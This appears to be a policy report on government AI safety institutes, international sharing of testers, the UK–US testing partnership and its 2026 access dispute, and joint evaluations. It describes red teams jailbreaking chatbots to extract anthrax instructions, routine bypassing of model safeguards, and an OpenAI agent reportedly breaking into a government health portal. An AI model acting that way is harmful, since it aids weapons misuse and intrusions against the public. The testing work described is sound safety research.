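# Shared experts for international AI safety testing, and the precedents of the IAEA and aviation safety

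## What government AI testing requires and what could be shared

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and others followed. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most published accounts of its work call it CAISI.

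These institutes compete for the same few specialists. The Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that every new international AI initiative takes time from a small community of government staff with some expertise. To save time, one government could borrow another's testers, use its tests or accept its findings. How much time this would save depends on what a test involves.

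### What happens in a test

Testing a model before its public release (pre-deployment testing) requires access that only the developer can give. Neither the British institute nor the American one, CAISI, has legal power to demand it, so CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. By May 2026 five companies had signed one: Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that such deals are bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees, and that the developer can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what anyone publishes afterwards.

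Next the institute decides which risks to test for. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and its remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attack, biological threats and chemical weapons. The AI Security Institute lists a wider range for its own research, including whether models behave as intended, whether they could sway people's views, and whether they could do AI research unaided, copy themselves or evade control. People in the field call the last three risks loss of control. The difference affects what two institutes can share, because they can only exchange findings on a risk that at least one of them tests.

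Testers then have to turn each risk into a set of tasks whose outcomes can be checked. For cyber attack, Britain's AI Security Institute builds "cyber ranges" (simulated networks for the model to break into) and capture-the-flag puzzles, where the model must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw, according to its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). One of the institute's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. For chemistry, the company Scale AI partnered with CAISI to build a benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) called DualChem, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

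Testing a model can take custom software as well as typed questions. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times reporter watched four UK AISI experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same "red team" (people who simulate attacks) needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

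On long tasks, a model's score also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A low score can therefore reflect a weak model or a small budget, and another government reading the score needs to know which.

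Scoring a network attack is fairly simple, because the tester can count how many of the 32 steps the model completed. Biology answers are harder to score because testers won't follow a recipe for anthrax to see whether it works. Someone who knows the subject has to judge how much the answer would help a person trying to make it.

After testing, UK AISI gives its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problems. It publishes some of its research but shares a good deal only with certain agencies and companies. CAISI used to publish assessments too. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told it to stop while they put a new executive order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried a report that CAISI had stopped publishing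 its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

### Who does the work, and for how much

The steps above need machine-learning engineers, penetration testers, biologists, chemists and a project manager. UK AISI has drawn its staff from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Brundage and colleagues expect that single auditing organisations will often lack some of the expertise they need, and suggest forming consortia or subcontracting. The same reasoning supports pooling experts between governments.

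Experts in AI testing are scarce largely because AI companies want to hire them too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector and that government should aim to attract them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In a 2026 job notice for CAISI, NIST invokes a special hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates".

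The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at UK AISI in May 2026, while the institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. Its budget is £66 million a year, and in October HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, put CAISI's funds for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year government loan, and reported that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. If that ratio is based on the count of roughly 100 UK AISI employees, CAISI has perhaps thirty.

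Published comparisons of the two budgets range from "almost six times" in Transformer to roughly ten times in FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. Most of the difference comes from whether CAISI's loan is counted. At the exchange rate in The New York Times' report, £66 million is about $88 million, which is nearly nine times CAISI's appropriation and nearly six times its total with the loan.

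The two institutes are much closer on pay. Most British offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The top figure consists of a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff. NIST (2025) advertised a research scientist's post at CAISI for $120,579 to $195,200. £145,000 is about $195,000, so the two maximums are almost the same. Many of the British staff gave up what The New York Times calls multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even $2 million, the minimum that phrase implies, would be about ten times the top of the British institute's usual range.

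Recruiting from the companies can create conflicts of interest and political disputes. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to lead CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days, reportedly in part because of its dispute with Anthropic. An international team would recruit from the same companies, and more governments would have opinions about each candidate's background.

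AI companies also keep much of the relevant knowledge to themselves. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes a "significant information asymmetry" in which competition keeps knowledge of the most advanced models secret, and the information that reaches policymakers tends to be infrequent, high-level and sanitised. The evidence is mixed on how far the UK AI Security Institute has overcome this. It claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches, but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. These accounts could both be true if the privileged access covers safety measures but not training. Even bringing all the world's government testers together would not close this gap, because it depends on what the companies agree to show.

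### People, methods and results

"Sharing experts" can mean three things. Governments can pool people, so that one tester works for more than one state. They can pool methods, meaning test procedures and software. Or they can pool results, with one state relying on another's findings.

Methods are the easiest to share, and UK AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) count such software among the things that institutes can exchange at very low risk, along with lessons about setting up an institute, standards for which models to test and for what, and definitions of an AI incident. They expect more reluctance to share techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, since a rival could use them to build stronger systems. Brundage and colleagues want audit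 criteria protected against gaming, but sharing a secret test gives developers another place from which they might obtain it.

Test results are more valuable to share, but also more awkward. Adan and colleagues say that sharing them would reduce duplicated work and let institutes learn about models they can't access. They also give two reasons why it may not happen. A company may be less willing to let an institute test its model voluntarily if the findings will be shared with other governments. A government may also withhold findings that bear on national security, such as how well a model assists cyber attacks, which are the findings other governments would most want.

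Security vetting makes experts hard to share. UK AISI can consider applicants of any nationality, but the programme manager's post in its cyber team requires a government security clearance. Candidates for that clearance should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years, a condition that a visiting expert from a partner institute might well not meet.

The arrangements that governments could choose run from loose to tight:

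- **Exchange of notes.** Each institute keeps its own staff and tells the others what it has learned. The British–American agreement of 2024 began from this and went somewhat further.
- **Joint exercise.** Several institutes design, run or analyse one test together, as the international network of institutes has done three times.
- **Secondment.** An employee works at another organisation for a period, usually on the home employer's payroll. UK AISI's job advertisement already allows for staff who join this way.
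- **Roster of experts on call.** Specialists stay in their ordinary jobs until someone summons them for a particular test.
- **Permanent international staff.** The testers work for an international body and answer to it, as inspectors do at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks nuclear material.

This order describes how closely the people work together, not whether anyone relies on their findings. Two institutes that only exchange reports could fully accept each other's conclusions, while every member state could recheck a permanent international team's findings from scratch.

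### An illustrative count

Institutes could save on staff by sharing experts instead of each employing their own. As a hypothetical example, if ten institutes each needed two experts in each of five fields, say cyber attack, biology, chemistry, loss of control and safeguards against misuse, each would employ 10 people, for a total of 100. One team that tested on behalf of all ten would employ 10.

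A roster would offer most of that saving only if the institutes were busy at different times. A pool needs enough staff to meet its members' peak demand, which would be 10 people if only one institute were testing at a time. But a new model reaches every country at about the same time, and every government wants an answer before or soon after it arrives. When Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI published its findings six days later. In such a week the ten institutes need all 100 people at once, and none has experts to spare.

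Lending experts still helps. An institute with no chemist can borrow one to cover a risk it would otherwise miss. Institutes can also divide the work of building test tasks in quieter months, since that work doesn't have to wait for a model release. Neither gain brings the total close to 10. CSIS had such savings in mind when it argued that institutes could save time and money by coordinating roles, but it warned that collaboration itself takes up staff time.

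Accepting each other's results reduces the number of experts needed, because each test is done only once. If *k* of the ten states insist on repeating every test themselves, the total is 10 + 10*k* people, with 10 for the shared team and 10 for each state that repeats the tests. Three such states bring the total to 40. Nine bring it back to 100, because the shared team then serves only one state. Alternatively, all ten states could accept the shared tests but each keep one person in each of the five fields to review the reports critically. That requires 10 + (10 × 5) = 60 people, so this reasonable caution uses up more than half of the saving.

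Pooling would save relatively little money. In the best case, ten governments would save 90 posts between them. At about £110,000 each, the middle of UK AISI's pay scale, that comes to some £10 million a year in salaries, while UK AISI alone costs £66 million. The better reason for pooling is that governments may find it very hard to hire 90 more such experts at these wages.

Duplicate testing also has some value, because countries that rely on a single team all miss whatever that team misses. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. That may only reflect the difference in resources, or which findings the companies chose to credit. Still, if CAISI alone had tested for everybody, some of those flaws might have gone unnoticed. A state that accepts foreign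 results also has to trust the testers' skill and their freedom to report what they find.

### Five questions for any arrangement

Whether states could come to rely on each other's testers depends on details that differ between arrangements, both in AI and in older fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Asking five questions about each arrangement makes these details clear.

1. **Who supplies the experts?** A government that lends a specialist goes without one, and a specialist on loan has a career waiting at home.
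2. **Who pays them?** The home employer, the host, an international budget and the company under test are all possible, and each gives somebody a hold over the tester.
3. **Who grants access to the thing tested?** In AI this is the developer, often a foreign one. In other fields it may be a state or a plant operator.
4. **Who sees the results?** The answer can range from the developer alone to the public, and CAISI's experience in 2026 shows that a government can change it at short notice.
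5. **What happens when a state or company refuses?** As things stand, a company that turns away UK AISI or CAISI breaks no legal duty to either, and one that lets them in is free to ignore their advice.

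## The British–American testing partnership and its 2026 access dispute

Britain and the United States agreed to work together on AI testing in April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that creates no legal duties. Both countries have since changed governments.

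### What the two governments promised in 2024

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* gives the main terms. The institutes would align their scientific methods, build a common approach to safety testing, and run at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model. The two countries would also share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. The institutes hoped to "tap into a collective pool of expertise" by exploring personnel exchanges.

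The plan therefore covered methods, results and people, but it was much vaguer about people. The summary at the top of the announcement lists "expert personnel exchanges" among the ways the institutes would develop shared capabilities, but further down the institutes only intend to explore such exchanges. The announcement does not specify how many people would take part, how long they would stay, who would pay, or whether visitors could work on models that companies had not yet released.

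The official statements about the partnership mention no completed staff exchange. In September 2026, when British officials had good reason to show how close the two countries were, they cited tests of OpenAI's models, daily contact with the companies and close work with the US government. They did not mention an American tester in London or a British one in Washington. Governments seldom announce temporary postings, so an exchange may have happened without publicity, but the public record shows only an intention to exchange staff.

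The promise to test a public model was easier to keep. Anyone can use such a model, so the institutes need no company's permission and learn nothing that a company would want to keep secret. Both countries later took part in the joint exercises of the international network of institutes. Before the end of 2024, they had also taken on the more ambitious task of jointly testing two models that were not yet public.

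### The joint tests of late 2024

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their new models before and after release. Britain's institute had its own arrangements with the companies. That autumn both institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and published a joint report in November. In December they published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1.

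Each institute used its own staff and largely its own tests. Both reports covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The report on Claude also covered safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests. For comparison, the testers ran the same tasks on earlier models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

The cyber results for Claude show why it can be hard for one government to rely on another's findings. The American institute used 40 public capture-the-flag puzzles. Claude solved 32.5% of them and the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of one puzzle. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. At the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", Claude solved 36% and the best comparison model 29%. An official who read only the American figures would have concluded that Claude was about level with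 the best comparison model or slightly behind, while the British figures put it ahead. Both results could be right, because the tasks were different and the gaps were small.

Both institutes found that the model's safeguards could be bypassed. The American institute tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and in most cases obtained answers that the model should have withheld. The British institute used public jailbreaks and some of its own, and also got past the safeguards routinely. Because the two teams used different methods, their shared conclusion is better evidence than either result alone.

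OpenAI's o1 did roughly as well as the comparison models on most tasks. Its clearest lead was in the American cyber test, where it solved 45% of the 40 puzzles and the next best model solved 35%. It also solved three cryptography puzzles that none of the others solved.

The institutes described their findings as preliminary because they had little time and limited resources. They showed that two governments could test the same unreleased model and publish the results together. However, they saved little labour on cyber testing, because both teams tested the same model in parallel. Since each government had its own result, neither had to decide whether to accept the other's.

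### The partnership in 2026

Officially, the partnership continues. In September 2026 the British government said in a statement carried by Business Standard that its institute "continues to work closely with the US government". In October The Indian Express reported that UK AISI was working with the US government and major developers to assess the latest models. Neither account describes a joint test like those of 2024 or makes clear whether the work with the US government involves CAISI's testers or only talks between officials.

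CAISI is also a weaker partner than its predecessor promised to be. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described an organisation that had lost staff and had no permanent leader, with the head of its parent institute serving as acting director. Two former officials said anonymously that CAISI reports informally to the White House. Some critics fear that this arrangement could let the administration alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

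These changes make it harder to repeat what the institutes did in 2024. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so it is unlikely to co-publish a joint report, though it may still share findings with UK AISI privately. Lending staff would also strain CAISI. If it has about thirty staff, sending two abroad would take away about 7% of its workforce, while UK AISI would lose about 2% by doing the same.

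The US government has become more involved in deciding who gets access to American models. After an intervention against Anthropic in June 2026, it set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, according to AFP's report in Arab News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The two institutes had each obtained access from the companies in 2024, but by the autumn of 2026 the White House was reportedly asking those companies to delay Britain's access.

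### How Britain nearly lost its early access

In the spring Anthropic gave Britain better access than its European neighbours. When the company limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected technology partners in April, UK AISI tested it. Of the eight European cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic about the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that the German agency had not been able to test Mythos directly.

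In June the US government placed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that effectively shut out foreign users, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Business Standard, that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* summarizes a Financial Times report that the ban even covered foreign employees of American AI companies. According to the same account, the government acted because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew the models from the world market for several weeks.

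On 16 June a peer told the House of Lords that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act on the June order. In the same exchange, a minister assured peers that UK AISI was one of very few organisations that had been able to use Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This left open whether the institute's staff could keep using the models once the order was in force.

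On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. UK AISI was not among them. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time anyone had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which did not verify the claim. Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving the institute out, but said the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

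Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, confirmed the gap when he wrote to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". If so, the company had not singled Britain out. De Zoete added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every leading company's models.

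Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 in the United States. They had no proof, but the suspicion became more plausible on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House and Anthropic did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and OpenAI declined to comment.

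#### The American reason and the British reply

The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reproduces the official's remark that "This has been our policy with every new frontier model".

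The argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws can find them in American hospitals and government networks, and whoever has the model first can learn of those flaws first. Google said that early testers of its Gemini 4 Argon had found a flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. A government that had just seen such a case would naturally want to protect its own systems before a powerful model was shared abroad.

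It is harder to see why that required the British to wait. UK AISI reports the weaknesses it finds to the developer, so its tests help protect American users too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before companies released their models. If the US review took up most of the time before a launch, the British tests would come too late or not happen at all. The two governments could have tested side by side, as they did in 2024, unless Washington worried about what the British might do with the model or how well they would protect it, and the official mentioned no such worry.

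The claim of a settled policy is also hard to reconcile with the fact that UK AISI had tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before release. US officials may have reviewed each model first and raised no objection, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In public, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, called Britain "a world leader in AI security" and said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Officials played down the likely effect, but ministers were privately lobbying to have the decision changed.

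#### The reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its objection. Reuters repeated the report in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* and received no immediate reply from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. In a speech the next day, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said his government had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited talks at the UN General Assembly and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

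Narayan's word "retain" matters because ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond the one Anthropic model. Several news reports went further than the evidence. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, for instance, described the end of a White House "ban", whereas Politico had reported a request for delay. Still, a company that had received a compulsory order in June might well treat a request in September as close to an order.

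The exact length of the dispute is unknown because nobody has published the dates on which the White House made and withdrew its request. The usual figure of seventeen days is the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was longer. When Narayan spoke, forty-one days after its launch, he did not say that the institute had received it.

He did confirm that UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon. Google had announced the model on 30 September, released it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, and voluntarily given the US government early access. The British tests therefore began, or at least became public, after some outsiders had the model but before a general release. They are weak evidence that the White House had lifted its request, since Politico had named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, as the companies concerned.

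Better evidence comes from December, when UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI said the institute had tested a version of the newer model before its release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. So two months after the dispute, British testers again had access to an OpenAI model before its release. No similar statement covers a new Anthropic model.

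When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg, in remarks carried by NDTV Profit, that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest generation. No published agreement supports that confidence, so ministers would have to settle the next dispute the same way, by talking to Washington and the companies.

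### What a visiting tester would run into

The dispute concerned models, but it also shows how hard it would be to carry out the staff exchanges in the 2024 memorandum. Suppose Britain posted a cyber specialist to CAISI for six months. Pay would be a small problem because the two institutes' top salaries are so close, but nationality could be a much larger one. If June's rule really did cover foreign staff at American AI companies, a similar rule would presumably also cover a foreign national visiting a government office. The specialist might have to leave the room whenever colleagues opened the model.

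An American posted to London would face a different barrier. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States, so an American working at UK AISI would still not have had access. Restrictions by organisation can therefore block American experts posted to Britain, just as restrictions by nationality block British experts posted to the United States. American developers and officials used both kinds of restriction within three months in 2026.

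Security clearance adds to the difficulty. A six-month visitor to UK AISI's cyber team would not meet the five-year residence condition for clearance, so the British authorities would have to accept one from the visitor's home country. Allied governments can make such arrangements, but the 2024 announcement contains nothing about them.

Companies have their own reason for caution, because testers often work with something more dangerous than the public product. In the December test, the two OpenAI models ran without the safeguards that usually stop a model from helping with an attack, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A developer that hands over such a version has agreed to trust one institute. If that institute then hosts staff from other governments, the developer must also trust those governments, or at least the rules that keep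 visitors from taking anything home. It may prefer to hand over less, which could leave the host with an extra tester but less access to the model.

The two institutes would also need to agree beforehand on what a visiting expert could report after returning home. A British specialist who found a serious flaw in an American model while working at CAISI would want to warn colleagues in London, who protect British hospitals from the same flaw, but CAISI might regard the finding as confidential. Without an agreement, the specialist would have to disappoint one of the institutes.

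These obstacles are smallest for work that does not involve an unreleased model, and there is a lot of such work. UK AISI's hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. The institute took five months to design, build and secure it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50 in computing charges. The testers had expected to keep using it for months.

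If models defeat tests that quickly, institutes will need many more people to build new ones. A visiting engineer could spend six months building a simulated network without seeing a model that any company wants to protect. The builders could try it out on models that are already public. They would still have to keep the design secret, because a developer that obtained it could train a model to pass, but the two governments would own the design and could decide whom to trust with it. These exchanges would not require Anthropic or the White House to approve sending a model abroad.

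One test does not prove that building has become the main bottleneck. The models faced no human defenders, and other companies' models may do worse on Zero Energy. But UK AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", so they may understate the problem.

### Would a legal right to test help?

UK AISI depends on goodwill because Parliament has never given it the power to demand access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that this makes its whole way of working vulnerable, because it centres on seeing models before release. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that in July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark began her answer by saying that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Three months later, a peer asked about binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd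 of Effra's reply, also in the Parallel Parliament archive, emphasised the institute's commitment to "rigorous, scientific research".

A legal power would help most against a company that wanted to sell a model in Britain but refused to have it tested. The government could make testing a condition of sale, and a company with many British customers would probably comply. The institute would also depend less on good relations with particular firms.

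It would have done much less in September, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British organisations and Parliament would have had no sale to attach a condition to. Had the White House turned its request into an order, a British law would have put the company under opposite demands from two governments. Anthropic is an American company with its models and most senior staff in the United States, so it would have had little choice but to obey the American one. The worst outcome for Britain would then be developers releasing their models there late or not at all.

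A duty to test could also make developers more guarded. Companies now give UK AISI things that might be hard to define in a statute, such as early versions of a model and versions without safeguards. If testing were compulsory, they might supply only what the law required. This is a reason to write the law carefully, and perhaps to keep voluntary agreements alongside it. But the complaint remains that, without a law, a company can refuse without having to explain why, as Anthropic did in September.

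### The renewed partnership with Canada

The day after Narayan's speech, Britain renewed an agreement with Canada. The two countries had first announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, a few weeks after the British–American memorandum. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promised regular exchanges on the capabilities of frontier AI, emerging risks and methods of evaluation. They also said they would be "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities".

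The new text uses "exploring", the same verb Britain and the United States used two and a half years earlier, and again gives no numbers, dates or budget. It is also a little more cautious about testing. Britain and the United States promised at least one joint exercise in their 2024 memorandum, while Britain and Canada are only exploring coordinated ones. But Canada's institute and UK AISI have had longer to learn what each can offer. The Cabinet Office describes the arrangement as combining Canadian strength in research with British expertise in testing. If that is right, the most useful exchanges would send Canadian researchers to London to help design tests and British testers to Canada to train others.

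The agreement is more specific about secrets. The two governments will improve how they share information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes intelligence partners, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, already have secure networks, cleared staff and rules for handling one another's material. An AI institute that used these channels would not have to negotiate all of these arrangements from scratch, and a government might use them to share a finding about cyber attacks that it would never put in an ordinary report.

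A warning sent through Five Eyes channels might not reach Japan, Singapore or France, which also have AI institutes but are outside the alliance. They could be left to discover the same danger themselves. The public might not hear of it either. Outside experts could not then check the work, and a government that later wanted to rely on it would have to take the testers' word.

Britain and Canada also plan to develop compatible standards so that each can recognise the other's "appropriate AI security practices". This could become a step towards mutual acceptance, in which one authority relies on another's tests instead of repeating them in full. For now the plan concerns practices, and neither government has said it will accept the other's verdict on a model.

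Closer ties between London and Ottawa would also not give either government a right to the models in dispute in 2026, which came from American companies. Under the June rule, a Canadian tester in London would have counted as a foreign national, just as British testers did. The two countries can share the work of building tests and studying the models they already have, but for early access to an American model, both still need the developer's consent and no objection from Washington.

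## Three joint tests by the international network of institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union, each with an AI safety institute or an office doing similar work, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members had published three joint testing exercises by July 2025, and no fourth had appeared by October 2026.

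### A forum with no staff of its own

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describe it in their mission statement (2024) as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They planned to work on research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and including countries at every level of development. They qualified each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement imposes no legal duties and provides for no common budget, staff or office.

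The research money announced at the launch also stayed with the governments and foundations that had pledged it. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, they committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, such as fake images made with AI. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years and Australia about $1.4 million a year, both through their own agencies. The $11 million includes only one year of each country's funding.

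The United States was the Network's first chair. In December 2025, after a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network thus dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done. The United States remained a member, and NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

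### The pilot of November 2024

Shortly before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out joint testing on Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the testers did not need special access from the company. The institutes' experts met weekly in October and November.

The testers used three public benchmarks, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). GSM8K has school maths problems, SQuAD2.0 has questions about passages that sometimes don't contain the answer, and MMMLU has questions in fourteen languages. The testers knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but they wanted to learn whether three teams could get the same score on the same test. Nuclear laboratories check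 one another in a similar way, by measuring the same material.

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean.

The teams exchanged code and read through the model's answers together to find out why their results differed. They traced the differences to the limit on how much the model could write and to the software that extracted the final answer from its text. If the limit cuts the model off too soon, or the software misses the answer, a problem that the model could solve counts as wrong. After the teams aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, although nobody had changed the model.

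On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately prompted the model differently. Singapore's team gave it basic instructions and four examples, and it scored 77.5. Britain's team gave it basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The American team also gave no examples, but it had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining more prescriptive instructions. With that approach, the model scored 82.7.

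These scores are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On this benchmark, *P* is the share of words in the model's answer that match the reference answer, and *R* is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer. If the right answer is "Paris" and the model outputs "It was probably Paris", then *P* is 1/4, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.4. A model can therefore score higher by giving shorter answers, even if its reading comprehension is no better. This may explain part of the American lead, since prescriptive instructions can specify the form of the answer.

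Such gaps could change a government's decision. Suppose these had been tests of a dangerous ability, and a government restricted any model that scored 80 or more. It would have restricted this model based on the American result but not the British one. The government could not have foreseen this disagreement from the published margins of error, which were only 0.3 and 0.4 points, while the scores were 9.4 points apart. Margins like these presumably cover chance variation within one team's set-up but not the effect of using a different one.

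The three teams could explain their differences because the model and questions were public and the teams were willing to share code. If one of them had used secret cyber tasks on an unreleased model, it would have had to show its partners the tasks and perhaps the model's attacks. States would therefore find it hardest to check each other's results on the tests that matter most for security.

### Two models in ten languages

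In the pilot, only the Americans ran the multilingual benchmark. The model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, but all the worked examples were in English, and members concluded that native speakers could help make the test fairer. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which was based on that idea, and the Network first published results in February 2025.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network's members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models with public weights, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaking attempts, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The members produced more than 6,000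 new translations.

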